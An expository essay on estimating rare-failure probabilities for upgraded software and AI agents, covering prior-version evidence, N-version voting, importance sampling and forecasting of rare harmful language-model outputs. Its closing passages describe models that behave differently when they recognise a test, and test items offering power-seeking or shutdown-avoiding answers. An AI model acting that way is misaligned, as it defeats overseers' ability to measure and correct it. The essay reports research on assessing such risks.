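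Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that A's pfd is at most 0.001, and 90% sure that B is no worse than A. In the worst case, the 1% doubt about A falls inside the 90%. A then fails every time, and B can fail every time too while still being "no worse". That leaves a probability of 89% that A is good and B is at least as good. In this 89%, the worst case puts B's pfd at exactly 0.001, and in the other 11% B always fails. Before any tests, B's expected pfd is therefore

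0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.001 ≈ 0.111

The table shows how this worst-case figure falls as B handles demands without failing. In the last column, the assessor also believes there is a 50% chance that A is perfect, meaning its pfd is zero.

| Clean demands on B | A's pfd at most 0.001 (99% sure) | Also a 50% chance that A is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00036 |
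| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.000037 |

Passing ten demands cuts the expected pfd of B about twentyfold, because a system that always fails can't pass even one. After a thousand, the expected pfd is almost as low as the figure the assessor was confident A met. For a modest requirement, this may be all the company needs.

In the middle column, however, further testing does not lower the worst case, which never falls below 0.001 even if the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A. This looks absurd, since a system with a pfd of 0.001 would pass 10,000 demands only about once in 22,000 attempts. The floor arises because the assessor has not said how belief is spread below it, as with the floor at 0.0005 for a single system. An assessor who ignored A and gave B a flat prior would have reached an expected pfd of 0.0001 after the same 10,000 demands, though a flat prior is hard to justify.

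The remedy is to include a probability that A is perfect. If that probability is 50% and the doubt about the improvement is 10%, there is at least a 40% chance that both systems are perfect. As with a single system, that chance removes the floor. This works only if the probability that A is perfect is larger than the doubt about the improvement. With a 95% chance that A is perfect, the worst case after 10,000 demands drops to 0.0000061.

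An assessor who can't justify any belief in perfection may still be able to give a full probability distribution for A's pfd. This lowers the floor on B's worst-case pfd but doesn't remove it, because doubt about the change limits what testing can show. In one example, Littlewood and colleagues gave A a distribution with a mean pfd of about 0.001. With c at 90%, no amount of testing brought B's worst-case figure below 0.000105, the value that A's pfd has a 10% chance of being under. With c at 99%, the floor was about 0.00001.

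### Why the old version's reliability is not a cautious starting point

An assessor who is certain that B is no worse than A could use their beliefs about A's pfd as the prior for B, then update it on B's tests. Littlewood and colleagues proved that this simpler method errs on the side of optimism, even though treating B as only as good as A seems conservative.

Suppose, for example, that A is equally likely to be perfect or to have a pfd of 0.01. The developers then make a change that would leave a perfect system perfect and would cut a pfd of 0.01 to 0.0001. B is certainly no worse than A, and it handles 1,000 demands without a failure. An assessor who used the belief about A as the prior for B would calculate an expected pfd of about 4 in 10 million, because a system with a pfd of 0.01 almost never passes 1,000 demands. The correct figure is about 5 in 100,000, more than a hundred times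 higher, because a system with a pfd of 0.0001 passes 1,000 demands about nine times out of ten, so the test hardly distinguishes it from a perfect one.

The improvement has turned a bad system that testing would have exposed into a mediocre one that testing is likely to miss. The shortcut does no harm before any tests, but it becomes too optimistic as clean demands accumulate. In one case that Littlewood and colleagues worked out, with c at 100%, the worst-case expected pfd after 100,000 clean demands was 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. The shortcut would have given about 9 × 10⁻⁶, roughly a third of that.

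### What can justify a claim of improvement

In 2020, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had assigned a number to c, although several industries relied on the idea informally. They suggested that an assessor might use 50% for a bug fix, which is cautious if fixes help more often than they harm. But a figure that low is of little use, because with the beliefs about A in the first example, it would put B's expected pfd before testing at about 0.51.

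Salako and colleagues extended the method to cover a change of environment as well as a change of system, and described what evidence could support a higher figure. In one case, a better team builds B to the same specification as A, using better methods. This is evidence about the two kinds of process, and B could still be an unusually poor product of the better one. In another case, B is a version of A with known defects removed, and the doubt should reflect how often similar fixes have reduced reliability.

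The argument is stronger when B is A with an independent safety monitor added. If the monitor can only trigger the safe action, A would also have failed on every demand where B fails unsafely. B's pfd therefore can't be higher than A's, whatever A's pfd is. Some doubt remains, because added safety equipment has occasionally made systems less safe.

The improvement can come from the environment instead. If testers over-represent the types of demand on which a system is most likely to fail, its pfd in service should be no higher than its pfd under test, provided that each type of demand is the same in both. An off-the-shelf controller with a good record in one factory may likewise be moved to a less demanding one. The belief that a new environment is no more demanding can be wrong, and Littlewood and colleagues cite the inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane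 5, as an example.

They also warn that a new component can be more reliable than the old one by its own specification and still make the whole system worse, if that specification misdescribes what the system needs. For example, the server agent might adopt a backup tool that makes fewer errors but takes longer, so that it is still running when the nightly database update starts.

A self-upgrading agent could also try to estimate c from its own history. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded n times out of n and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). An agent whose last 18 upgrades all went well would get 95%. This estimate assumes that the next upgrade is similar to the earlier ones, and it requires someone to know that each of the 18 was no worse than its predecessor. If the harm would be rare, nobody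 can know that without running the system for a long time.

### When the new version has hardly run

The old record matters most just after a change, when the new version has little record of its own. Salako and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that has been tested in one city and is about to enter service in another. Its makers want 95% confidence that it causes no more than one fatal accident per 100 million miles, roughly the average for American drivers. They are already 90% sure that in each city it meets a design target a hundred times stricter. If they are also 95% sure that the new city is no more dangerous for it than the old one, the formula in the paper gives these requirements:

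| Fatality-free miles in the old city | Fatality-free miles needed in the new city |
|---|---|
| None | 75 million |
| 1 | 81 million |
| 75 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 7.5 billion | 87 million |

At best, the record from the old city reduces the driving required in the new one by more than three-quarters. But the first clean mile in the old city makes the requirement stricter, and so does a very long record there. Both effects come from the worst-case belief, which includes a small chance that the car always fails in the old city and is excellent in the new one. A single clean mile in the old city rules out this possibility, which had counted in the car's favour.

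The worst case also includes a small chance that the car is almost perfect in the old city and just misses the requirement in the new one. Billions of clean miles in the old city make this combination look more and more likely. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find such a belief unreasonable. They reply that the stated beliefs don't exclude it, and that an absurd worst case should prompt assessors to look for evidence they have left out.

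Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, found that a form of evidence they call unconditional improvement removes both effects. With this evidence, the new version has probability c of being no worse than the old one, *whatever the old one's failure probability is*. The added safety monitor is an example, but a replacement from a better process is not, because its c is only the probability that a typical product of the new process is better than a typical product of the old one.

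With unconditional improvement, every clean mile before the change increases confidence after it. The gain has a limit, which they derive by letting the old record grow without end. If p is the failure probability the engineers want to claim, ε is the stricter design target and n is the number of clean miles since the change, the worst-case odds that the claim is true approach

c/(1 − c) × ((1 − ε)/(1 − p))ⁿ

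When the new version has not yet run, n is zero and the confidence is c. If the company is only 95% sure that the upgrade did no harm, the old version's record alone can't make it more than 95% confident in the new version's reliability, however long that record is. Higher confidence requires running the new version. For the self-driving car, reaching 99% confidence would take about 242 million failure-free miles with no earlier record, and 167 million with an endless one.

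The calculation can include a belief that the system may be free of faults. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, combined this belief with the record before a change. They found that the old evidence helps substantially while experience after the change is still scarce. How much it helps depends on the strength of the analysis showing that the change did not reduce safety.

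It can take a lot of old evidence to replace a little new evidence. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered an unmodified self-driving car that passes from winter into summer. Adverse situations made up 14% of its winter driving and 9% of its summer driving. They took this difference to justify 90% confidence that summer was no worse. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit was levelling off. They did not assume unconditional improvement, and by the 2021 formula a winter record longer than about 2,200 scenarios would start to lower confidence again. They leave software updates to future work, so the 2022 and 2024 results are more relevant to a modified program.

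All these models treat every demand alike, so they undervalue the incumbent's record of long uninterrupted operation. If the incumbent ran for two years without a restart, it ran far longer than a 1,000-hour test of the candidate can. Where the upgrade leaves the long-running code and its stored data untouched, those two years may be the best available evidence about defects that appear only after long operation.

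The record also has to distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad examined logs that record each failure of a driving monitor but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. They found that an assessor who tries to use such logs cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The server agent's logs would have the same weakness if they counted failed jobs without separating needless alerts from lost backups.

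## Experiments: predicting reliability from debugging and from duplicate programs

The methods described so far use only how long each version ran and how often it failed. Developers usually also know how the program improved as they removed its faults. If the improvement follows a regular pattern, they might extend the pattern to predict a failure rate too low to measure. They could also write the program several times and let the resulting programs vote, so that a mistake in one does no harm. Researchers tested both ideas in the 1980s and repeated the voting experiment in 2026 with programs written by AI.

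### Extrapolating from debugging

A tester runs a program until it fails, a programmer removes the fault, and the tester starts again. A *reliability growth model* is a formula fitted to the resulting series of failures. It estimates how reliable the program is after the latest repair and how reliable it will become. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) says that these models now often give good predictions, but only for fairly modest levels of reliability.

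Nagel and Skrivan (1982), working at Boeing, studied six programs in this way for NASA. The logarithm of the failure rate fell almost in a straight line as the number of corrected errors rose, which means that each repair divided the rate by roughly the same factor. A later NASA experiment on radar tracking software, *An experiment in software reliability*, found approximately the same pattern. These are the results for one of the six programs, known as A1:

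| Repairs so far | Share of inputs on which A1 failed | Reduction since the previous repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | – |
| 2 | 10.7% | 9-fold |
| 3 | 0.26% | 41-fold |
| 4 | 0.21% | 1.2-fold |
| 5 | 0.118% | 1.8-fold |
| 6 | 0.077% | 1.5-fold |

Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures. On that line, each removal cuts the failure probability to about a quarter. They extrapolated that A1 would meet the flight controller's requirement of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input after 23 removals. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so at ten inputs a second, the tester would wait about 340,000 years for it to appear. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

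The extrapolation saves so little time because the last bug has to cause failures almost as rarely as the requirement permits. If each repair divides the failure rate by four, the rate just before the last repair is at most about four times the target. Finding that bug therefore takes at least a quarter of the 1.14 million years it would take to see one failure from a program that only just meets the target. Even for a system that receives one input a minute and a tester who can run inputs a thousand times faster, Butler and Finelli put the wait for the last bug at between 19 and 66 years.

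The straight line is also optimistic for A1. Its last three repairs each cut the failure probability by only about a third, and after the sixth the measured figure was three times higher than the line. If repairs had continued at that rate, A1 would have needed about 65 more, not 17. Six measurements are a weak basis for a prediction eleven orders of magnitude below the last one.

Littlewood and Strigini show a similar slowdown in failure data from a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was about 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After the 130th, it was about 70 times. Over those 90 repairs, the testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. This is probably because faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures, and testing reveals the frequent ones first. The remaining faults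 take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less.

A growth model also assumes that the trend continues through the very last repair. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini warn that a new debugging team or an added function can break the trend, and that the last fix may be a bad one. If the failure rates of the server agent's last twenty versions improved steadily, that would be some evidence about its typical upgrade, but a candidate with a new backup feature may not be typical.

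### Letting separately written programs vote

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write N programs from the same specification. All of them run on every input, and the system uses the majority output. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where three components with separate power supplies and housings can plausibly wear out independently.

If three programs each fail on a given run with probability p, and do so independently, the chance that at least two fail together is

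3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

For a p of 10⁻⁶, this is about 3 × 10⁻¹². Butler and Finelli apply it to a system that runs once a second. Each program alone would fail about every 12 days, but at least two of the three would fail together, defeating the majority vote, only about once in 10,000 years. A tester could support the 10⁻⁶ figure with about five weeks of failure-free running per program, so if the programs fail independently, a few weeks of testing seems to be enough to claim ultra-high reliability.

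Multiplying p by p to get the system's failure probability is valid only if the programs fail independently. If they may fail together for a common reason, the same figures are compatible with a system failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1% an hour.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which reads radar points and uses 15 geometric conditions to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

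The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and the number of shared failures was about 100 standard deviations above what independence predicts.

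Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program had to use. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved students from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them.

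Voting still helped a good deal. On average, a vote among three of the programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million.

### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process and classroom programmers, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Their own experiment used six two-person teams, a 64-page specification and stricter rules. They removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and found only one identical pair among those faults.

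In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a voter compares only the outputs. The critics had published no failure rates for their six programs, so nobody could compare their results with Knight and Leveson's. The long specification had also prescribed algorithms and variables, which left the teams less room to differ. NASA later ran 20 programs, developed by a method close to the critics' own, on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence. One of the former students took part in the NASA study.

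Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence, and they claimed little beyond it. They said that their result applied to one small application, that other programs might behave differently, and that N-version programming might still reach a required reliability with more versions. Their critics reasonably argued that better development might remove more shared faults, but the one relevant figure from the critics' own experiment is discouraging. Testing after acceptance found five more faults in the six programs, and two of the five were identical. Shared faults may be more likely than others to survive testing, because whatever misled the programmers can also mislead the people who write the tests.

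### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programs written by people working in complete isolation can still fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 that this happens because some inputs are harder than others for every programmer. Knight and Leveson's students, for instance, gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had caused them most trouble. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*.

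Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that a tenth of all the programs people might write fail on any given hard input, and that no program fails on the rest. A randomly chosen program then fails on one input in a thousand, and independence would predict that two programs fail together on one in a million. In fact, both fail on a hard input with probability 0.1 × 0.1, and 1% of inputs are hard, so they fail together on one input in 10,000. In general, if θ is the proportion of possible programs that fail on a particular input, then

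P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* adds that the quantities in this model are difficult to estimate. The model explains why programs fail together but does not predict how often the next two will.

In the model, making two teams use different methods can reduce the failures their programs share, because the inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for the other. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which can be negative, so the two programs could in theory fail together less often than independent ones would. For systems in which two out of three programs must be right, however, Littlewood and Miller found no simple way to choose the best mix of methods without assuming conditions that nobody can verify in practice.

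### Why no experiment can confirm independence

Knight and Leveson could detect dependence because their programs failed together often enough to observe. Butler and Finelli describe a case in which joint failures are too rare to expect in testing. Three programs each fail about once in 100,000 hours, so if they failed independently, the rate of coincident failures would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate is instead 10⁻⁷ per hour and a tester runs the three programs side by side for 100 years, each will fail about nine times, but there is a 92% chance that no two will fail together.

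A hundred years of testing without a coincident failure is almost as likely under the true rate as under independence, so it barely favours either. A tester might well conclude from it that the programs fail independently, and so claim a rate more than 300 times lower than the true one. By the zero-failure bound, the result supports only the claim that the coincident failure rate is at most about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

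The same difficulty affects any formula that allows for partial dependence. Researchers can fit the formula to programs that fail often, but they can't check it on extremely reliable ones, whose failures are too rare to observe. An experiment can therefore refute or support independence at ordinary levels of reliability, but applying the result to ultra-reliable systems is extrapolation.

### When AI models write the programs

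Cost used to be the main practical obstacle to N-version programming, and AI coding agents have largely removed it. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification, the same 200-test entry requirement and a million random inputs. They used five agent systems, three programming languages and 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests.

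Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. The others failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, with 429 coincidences against an expected 115. That comparison understates the dependence, because one very unreliable program accounts for most of the expected coincidences. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, there were 419 coincidences against an expected 2.7. The main cause was a single geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the agent or the language did not prevent this. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

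Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that voting is worthwhile, since it cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This threefold gain is much smaller than the seventeenfold gain in the student experiment. Voting mostly protected against the few worst programs. The programs from OpenAI's Codex, one of the five systems, had no observed failures after passing the entry tests, so using only Codex programs would have reduced failures more than voting did.

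*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with more varied tasks, but mostly smaller or older models. Twelve models solved 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Voting among three or five programs achieved only 43% or 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure dropped to 27% for three and 24% for five. Programs were more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Changing the prompt, even to ask for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference.

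AI models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone pushes all the errors in the same direction.

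It isn't clear whether stronger models will make this better or worse. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models gave more similar wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from stronger models failed on more distinctive inputs. The two studies measured different things on different kinds of task, and neither result can safely be applied to the other's.

### Using one version to check another

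Some testers run two versions of a program on many inputs and assume that the output is correct whenever the versions agree, which saves them from working out the right answers. Knight and Leveson objected that this method relies on the versions failing independently. In their published counts, when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input about 2% of the time, compared with 0.07% on an average input. Comparing two of their programs would therefore have exposed at least 98% of the failures. That is very useful in ordinary testing, but it lowers the rate of undetected failures only about fiftyfold, compared with about 1,400-fold if the programs had failed independently.

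A self-upgrading agent would probably do worse, because its candidate is a modified copy of the incumbent. None of these experiments compared an agent with a successor it had built itself. The closest case is a pair of Llama models in Kim and colleagues' study, one based on a close relative of the other. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. If the server agent's candidate agrees with the incumbent about a backup schedule, their agreement is weak evidence that the schedule is safe.

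Agreement is better evidence that the upgrade has done no harm. If both versions give the same output on a task, the candidate is no worse than the incumbent on that task, even if both are wrong. The company can run the two side by side and investigate every difference, without needing an oracle for the tasks where they agree. The amount of testing still limits what it can conclude, as in any failure-free test.

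When the versions do differ, someone has to decide which is right, and the incumbent is a poor judge. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever it had made a mistake. An incumbent that grades its replacement may therefore approve the faults they share and reject some of the improvements.

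Some engineers avoid having to decide which of two disagreeing programs is right. On the Airbus A310, two different programs control the slats and flaps. If their outputs diverge too far, the system disconnects and the crew lands using backup procedures. A Swedish railway compares two programs in a similar way and turns its signals red if they disagree. The company with the server agent could keep the incumbent if it finds a difference it can't explain, provided the incumbent is still safe to run.

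## Experiments: estimating rare failures from fewer trials

Knight and Leveson's million random inputs were enough to measure their students' programs because most of the programs failed on some of them. The same test would probably reveal no failures in a program that fails once in a hundred million inputs. Statisticians have two ways to estimate such a small probability. One is to produce the dangerous conditions on purpose and then correct the estimate for having done so. The other is to measure how close the system came to failing and extrapolate from the worst cases. Both need far fewer trials than ordinary testing, but they rely on assumptions that the trials can't fully check.

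### Producing dangerous cases on purpose

In *importance sampling*, the tester deliberately over-represents dangerous situations and gives each resulting failure a smaller weight. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real use, and q(x) its probability in the test. After n trials drawn from q, the estimate is

pfd ≈ (1/n) × (sum of p(x)/q(x) over the trials that failed)

Suppose one in 10,000 of the server agent's jobs arrives when a disk is nearly full, and the candidate fails on a tenth of those jobs and on no others. Its pfd is 10⁻⁵, so there is a 99% chance that 1,000 ordinary test jobs will show no failure. The tester instead makes the disk nearly full in half of the 1,000 jobs, and the candidate fails about 50 times. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, which is 10⁻⁵. The estimate would typically be off by about 14% by chance.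 An ordinary test would need about five million jobs to be as precise.

Suppose that the candidate also fails whenever a security certificate expires during a job, which happens once in 10,000 jobs. Its true pfd is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. If certificates never expire in the simulator, q is zero for those jobs, so they contribute nothing to the sum. The estimate stays at 10⁻⁵, one-eleventh of the true value, however many jobs the tester runs.

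Including such jobs very rarely hardly helps. If certificates expire in one simulated job in a million, a test of 1,000 jobs will almost certainly contain no such job. About one test in a thousand will contain one, and that failure, with a weight of 100, will raise the estimate to 0.1. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly every tester would get a figure that is far too low.

The tester also has to know p. If nearly full disks are ten times more common in service than the company thinks, the estimated risk from them will be ten times too low.

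### Accelerated driving tests

Self-driving cars were an early use of this method, because dangerous moments are rare on ordinary roads. Ding Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios*, started from records of how drivers in Michigan change lanes. They made simulated drivers cut in front of an automated car more dangerously than real drivers usually do, and reweighted the results. A thousand simulated miles contained as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles of ordinary driving. The result depends on the statistical model of how people cut in, and it covers only collisions caused by cutting in.

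A tester who doesn't know which situations are dangerous has to find them first. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato and colleagues used the failures of weaker versions of an agent to learn which situations were likely to make it fail. In driving and humanoid-control simulations, this method found failures and estimated their rates orders of magnitude faster than random testing. Testers could use earlier versions of the server agent in the same way, but those versions' failures wouldn't help them find a fault that the latest change introduced.

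In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to drive adversarially at critical moments, and tested a real automated car on tracks among simulated traffic. They reported that this made estimating the crash rate in simulated traffic a thousand to a hundred thousand times faster. Whether the same rate holds on real roads depends on how well the simulated drivers represent real ones.

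### Rare outputs from language models

A language model can give a different answer each time it receives the same request, so it may refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this with 313 harmful requests and five small open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% got at least one. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

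Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations that made refusals less likely. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by p/q, where p is the probability the original model assigned to that answer and q is the probability the unsafe version assigned to it. Language models calculate these probabilities as they write, so both are known, which is a large advantage over driving tests. To keep q from being zero where p is not, they could blend some of the original model into the unsafe one, or switch back to the original partway through an answer.

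The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have had only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues could check this accuracy only for requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary attempts, so the comparison stops at about 10⁻⁴. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², which nobody could confirm by sampling. A kind of harm that the added vector doesn't make more likely could also be too rare in the sample to affect the estimate, like the expiring certificates.

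The exact wording of a request also mattered a great deal. Another model reworded each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the target. For the Phi-4 request with the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹², the most harmful rewording had an estimated probability of 1.5 × 10⁻³. A very low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of what will happen when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

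The experiments covered single answers from models that don't reason at length first. Angell and colleagues show how to extend the formula to longer exchanges by multiplying the ratios for each turn, but the weights can become extreme. If an unsafe version of the server agent is twice as likely as the original to take each of 20 steps, a failure after the last step has a weight of about one millionth. A few runs with unusually large weights could then largely determine the estimate.

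### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

Extreme value theory describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample gets bigger. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used it to predict how a model would behave after release, based on tests with orders of magnitude fewer queries than it would then receive. For each query they measured the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester can measure this probability even if the behaviour is too unlikely to appear in a single answer.

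If pₙ is the elicitation probability of the one-in-n worst query, their method assumes that for large n

−log pₙ = K × n^(−c)

where K and c are constants that the tester estimates from the ten worst queries in the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then shrinks the logarithm of the probability by the same factor. In the example below, the tester has measured the first two rows and calculates the others. The last column shows what happens if the worst query in a thousand turns out ten times less dangerous, which could easily happen by chance.

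| Worst query in | Elicitation probability | With a milder second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 (measured) | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 90 |

In the middle column the exponent halves at each step, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1. The behaviour would almost certainly not appear if a thousand queries were each answered once, but the tester can still predict that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce it one time in ten. One milder measurement would lower that forecast by a factor of nine.

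The method can also miss a failure region. Suppose that one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always triggers the behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query. The other queries would still follow a smooth curve, with no sign of the phrase. A conventional deterministic program is even harder to assess, because it either always fails on a given input or never does. The tester would need some other measure of how close the program came to failing, such as the smallest gap between two cars.

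Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using 100,000 generated queries for each. They used up to 1,000 queries as the test to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86% of those that used 900 queries to forecast 90,000.

The average error was much larger, a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). If nearly three-quarters of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. Most of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries underestimated 72% of the time.

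The forecasts were more accurate in a test closer to ordinary use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of background instructions, and one answer to each question was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing such an answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when the test had produced no probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

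None of these forecasts went more than three orders of magnitude beyond the data. Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of queries needs only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but they could not check this. Their result also depends on drawing the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, but real users change what they ask as a model becomes more capable, and attackers adapt to whatever it refuses.

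Angell and colleagues later combined the two methods, using their importance sampling estimates to forecast the worst-case risk on new requests. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This forecast extrapolates much less far, to only a little over twice as many requests as they had measured.

### How consistent current AI is

These methods are most useful when ordinary testing finds no failures. On many everyday tasks, AI models still fail often enough for a short test to find many failures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right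 consistently across repeated tries and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rate of solving a family at least once and the rate of solving it consistently ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

Part of the fall from 97% to 86% is expected, because four independent tries with a 97% chance of success all succeed only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also started each family of prompts from a question that at least one model had got wrong in trials, so the prompts were unusually hard for AI and the scores aren't failure rates for ordinary use. Still, a success rate of 98% on easy questions is a pfd of 0.02, and a tester needs only about 150 demands without a failure to rule out a pfd that high with 95% confidence.

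The server agent's work is closer to the tasks that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues used in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer service tasks, running each task five times. Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the more open-ended assistant tasks.

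Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes by averaging (2s − 1)² across tasks, where s is the share of runs in which the agent completed a task. A task completed in four runs out of five scores 0.36, while one that the agent always completes or always fails scores 1. By this measure, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled unresponsive tools well, but many did noticeably worse when only the wording of the instructions changed. Newer models gave more accurate estimates of their own confidence, but on the assistant tasks they were no better than older models at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

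Five runs per task can expose inconsistency but are too few to demonstrate reliability. An agent that completed all 26 customer service tasks five times would have 130 clean runs, enough to show only that its pfd is below about 2% at 95% confidence. A review of the field, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), adds that a run should count as a success only if it leaves the system in the correct state and causes no collateral effects, and that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. An average over all failures is therefore a poor measure of the ones that matter most to the company, such as a lost backup.

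### When the model recognises the test

A conventional program behaves the same way in a test as in service if it receives the same inputs, but an AI model may notice signs that it is being tested and act differently because of them. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.

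Signs that a model is being tested are part of its input, and they are present in every trial but absent in service. This breaks the assumption that test inputs follow the operational profile. In importance sampling terms, if the model can always tell a test from real work, the tester never samples from the region of real work, and extra trials don't help.

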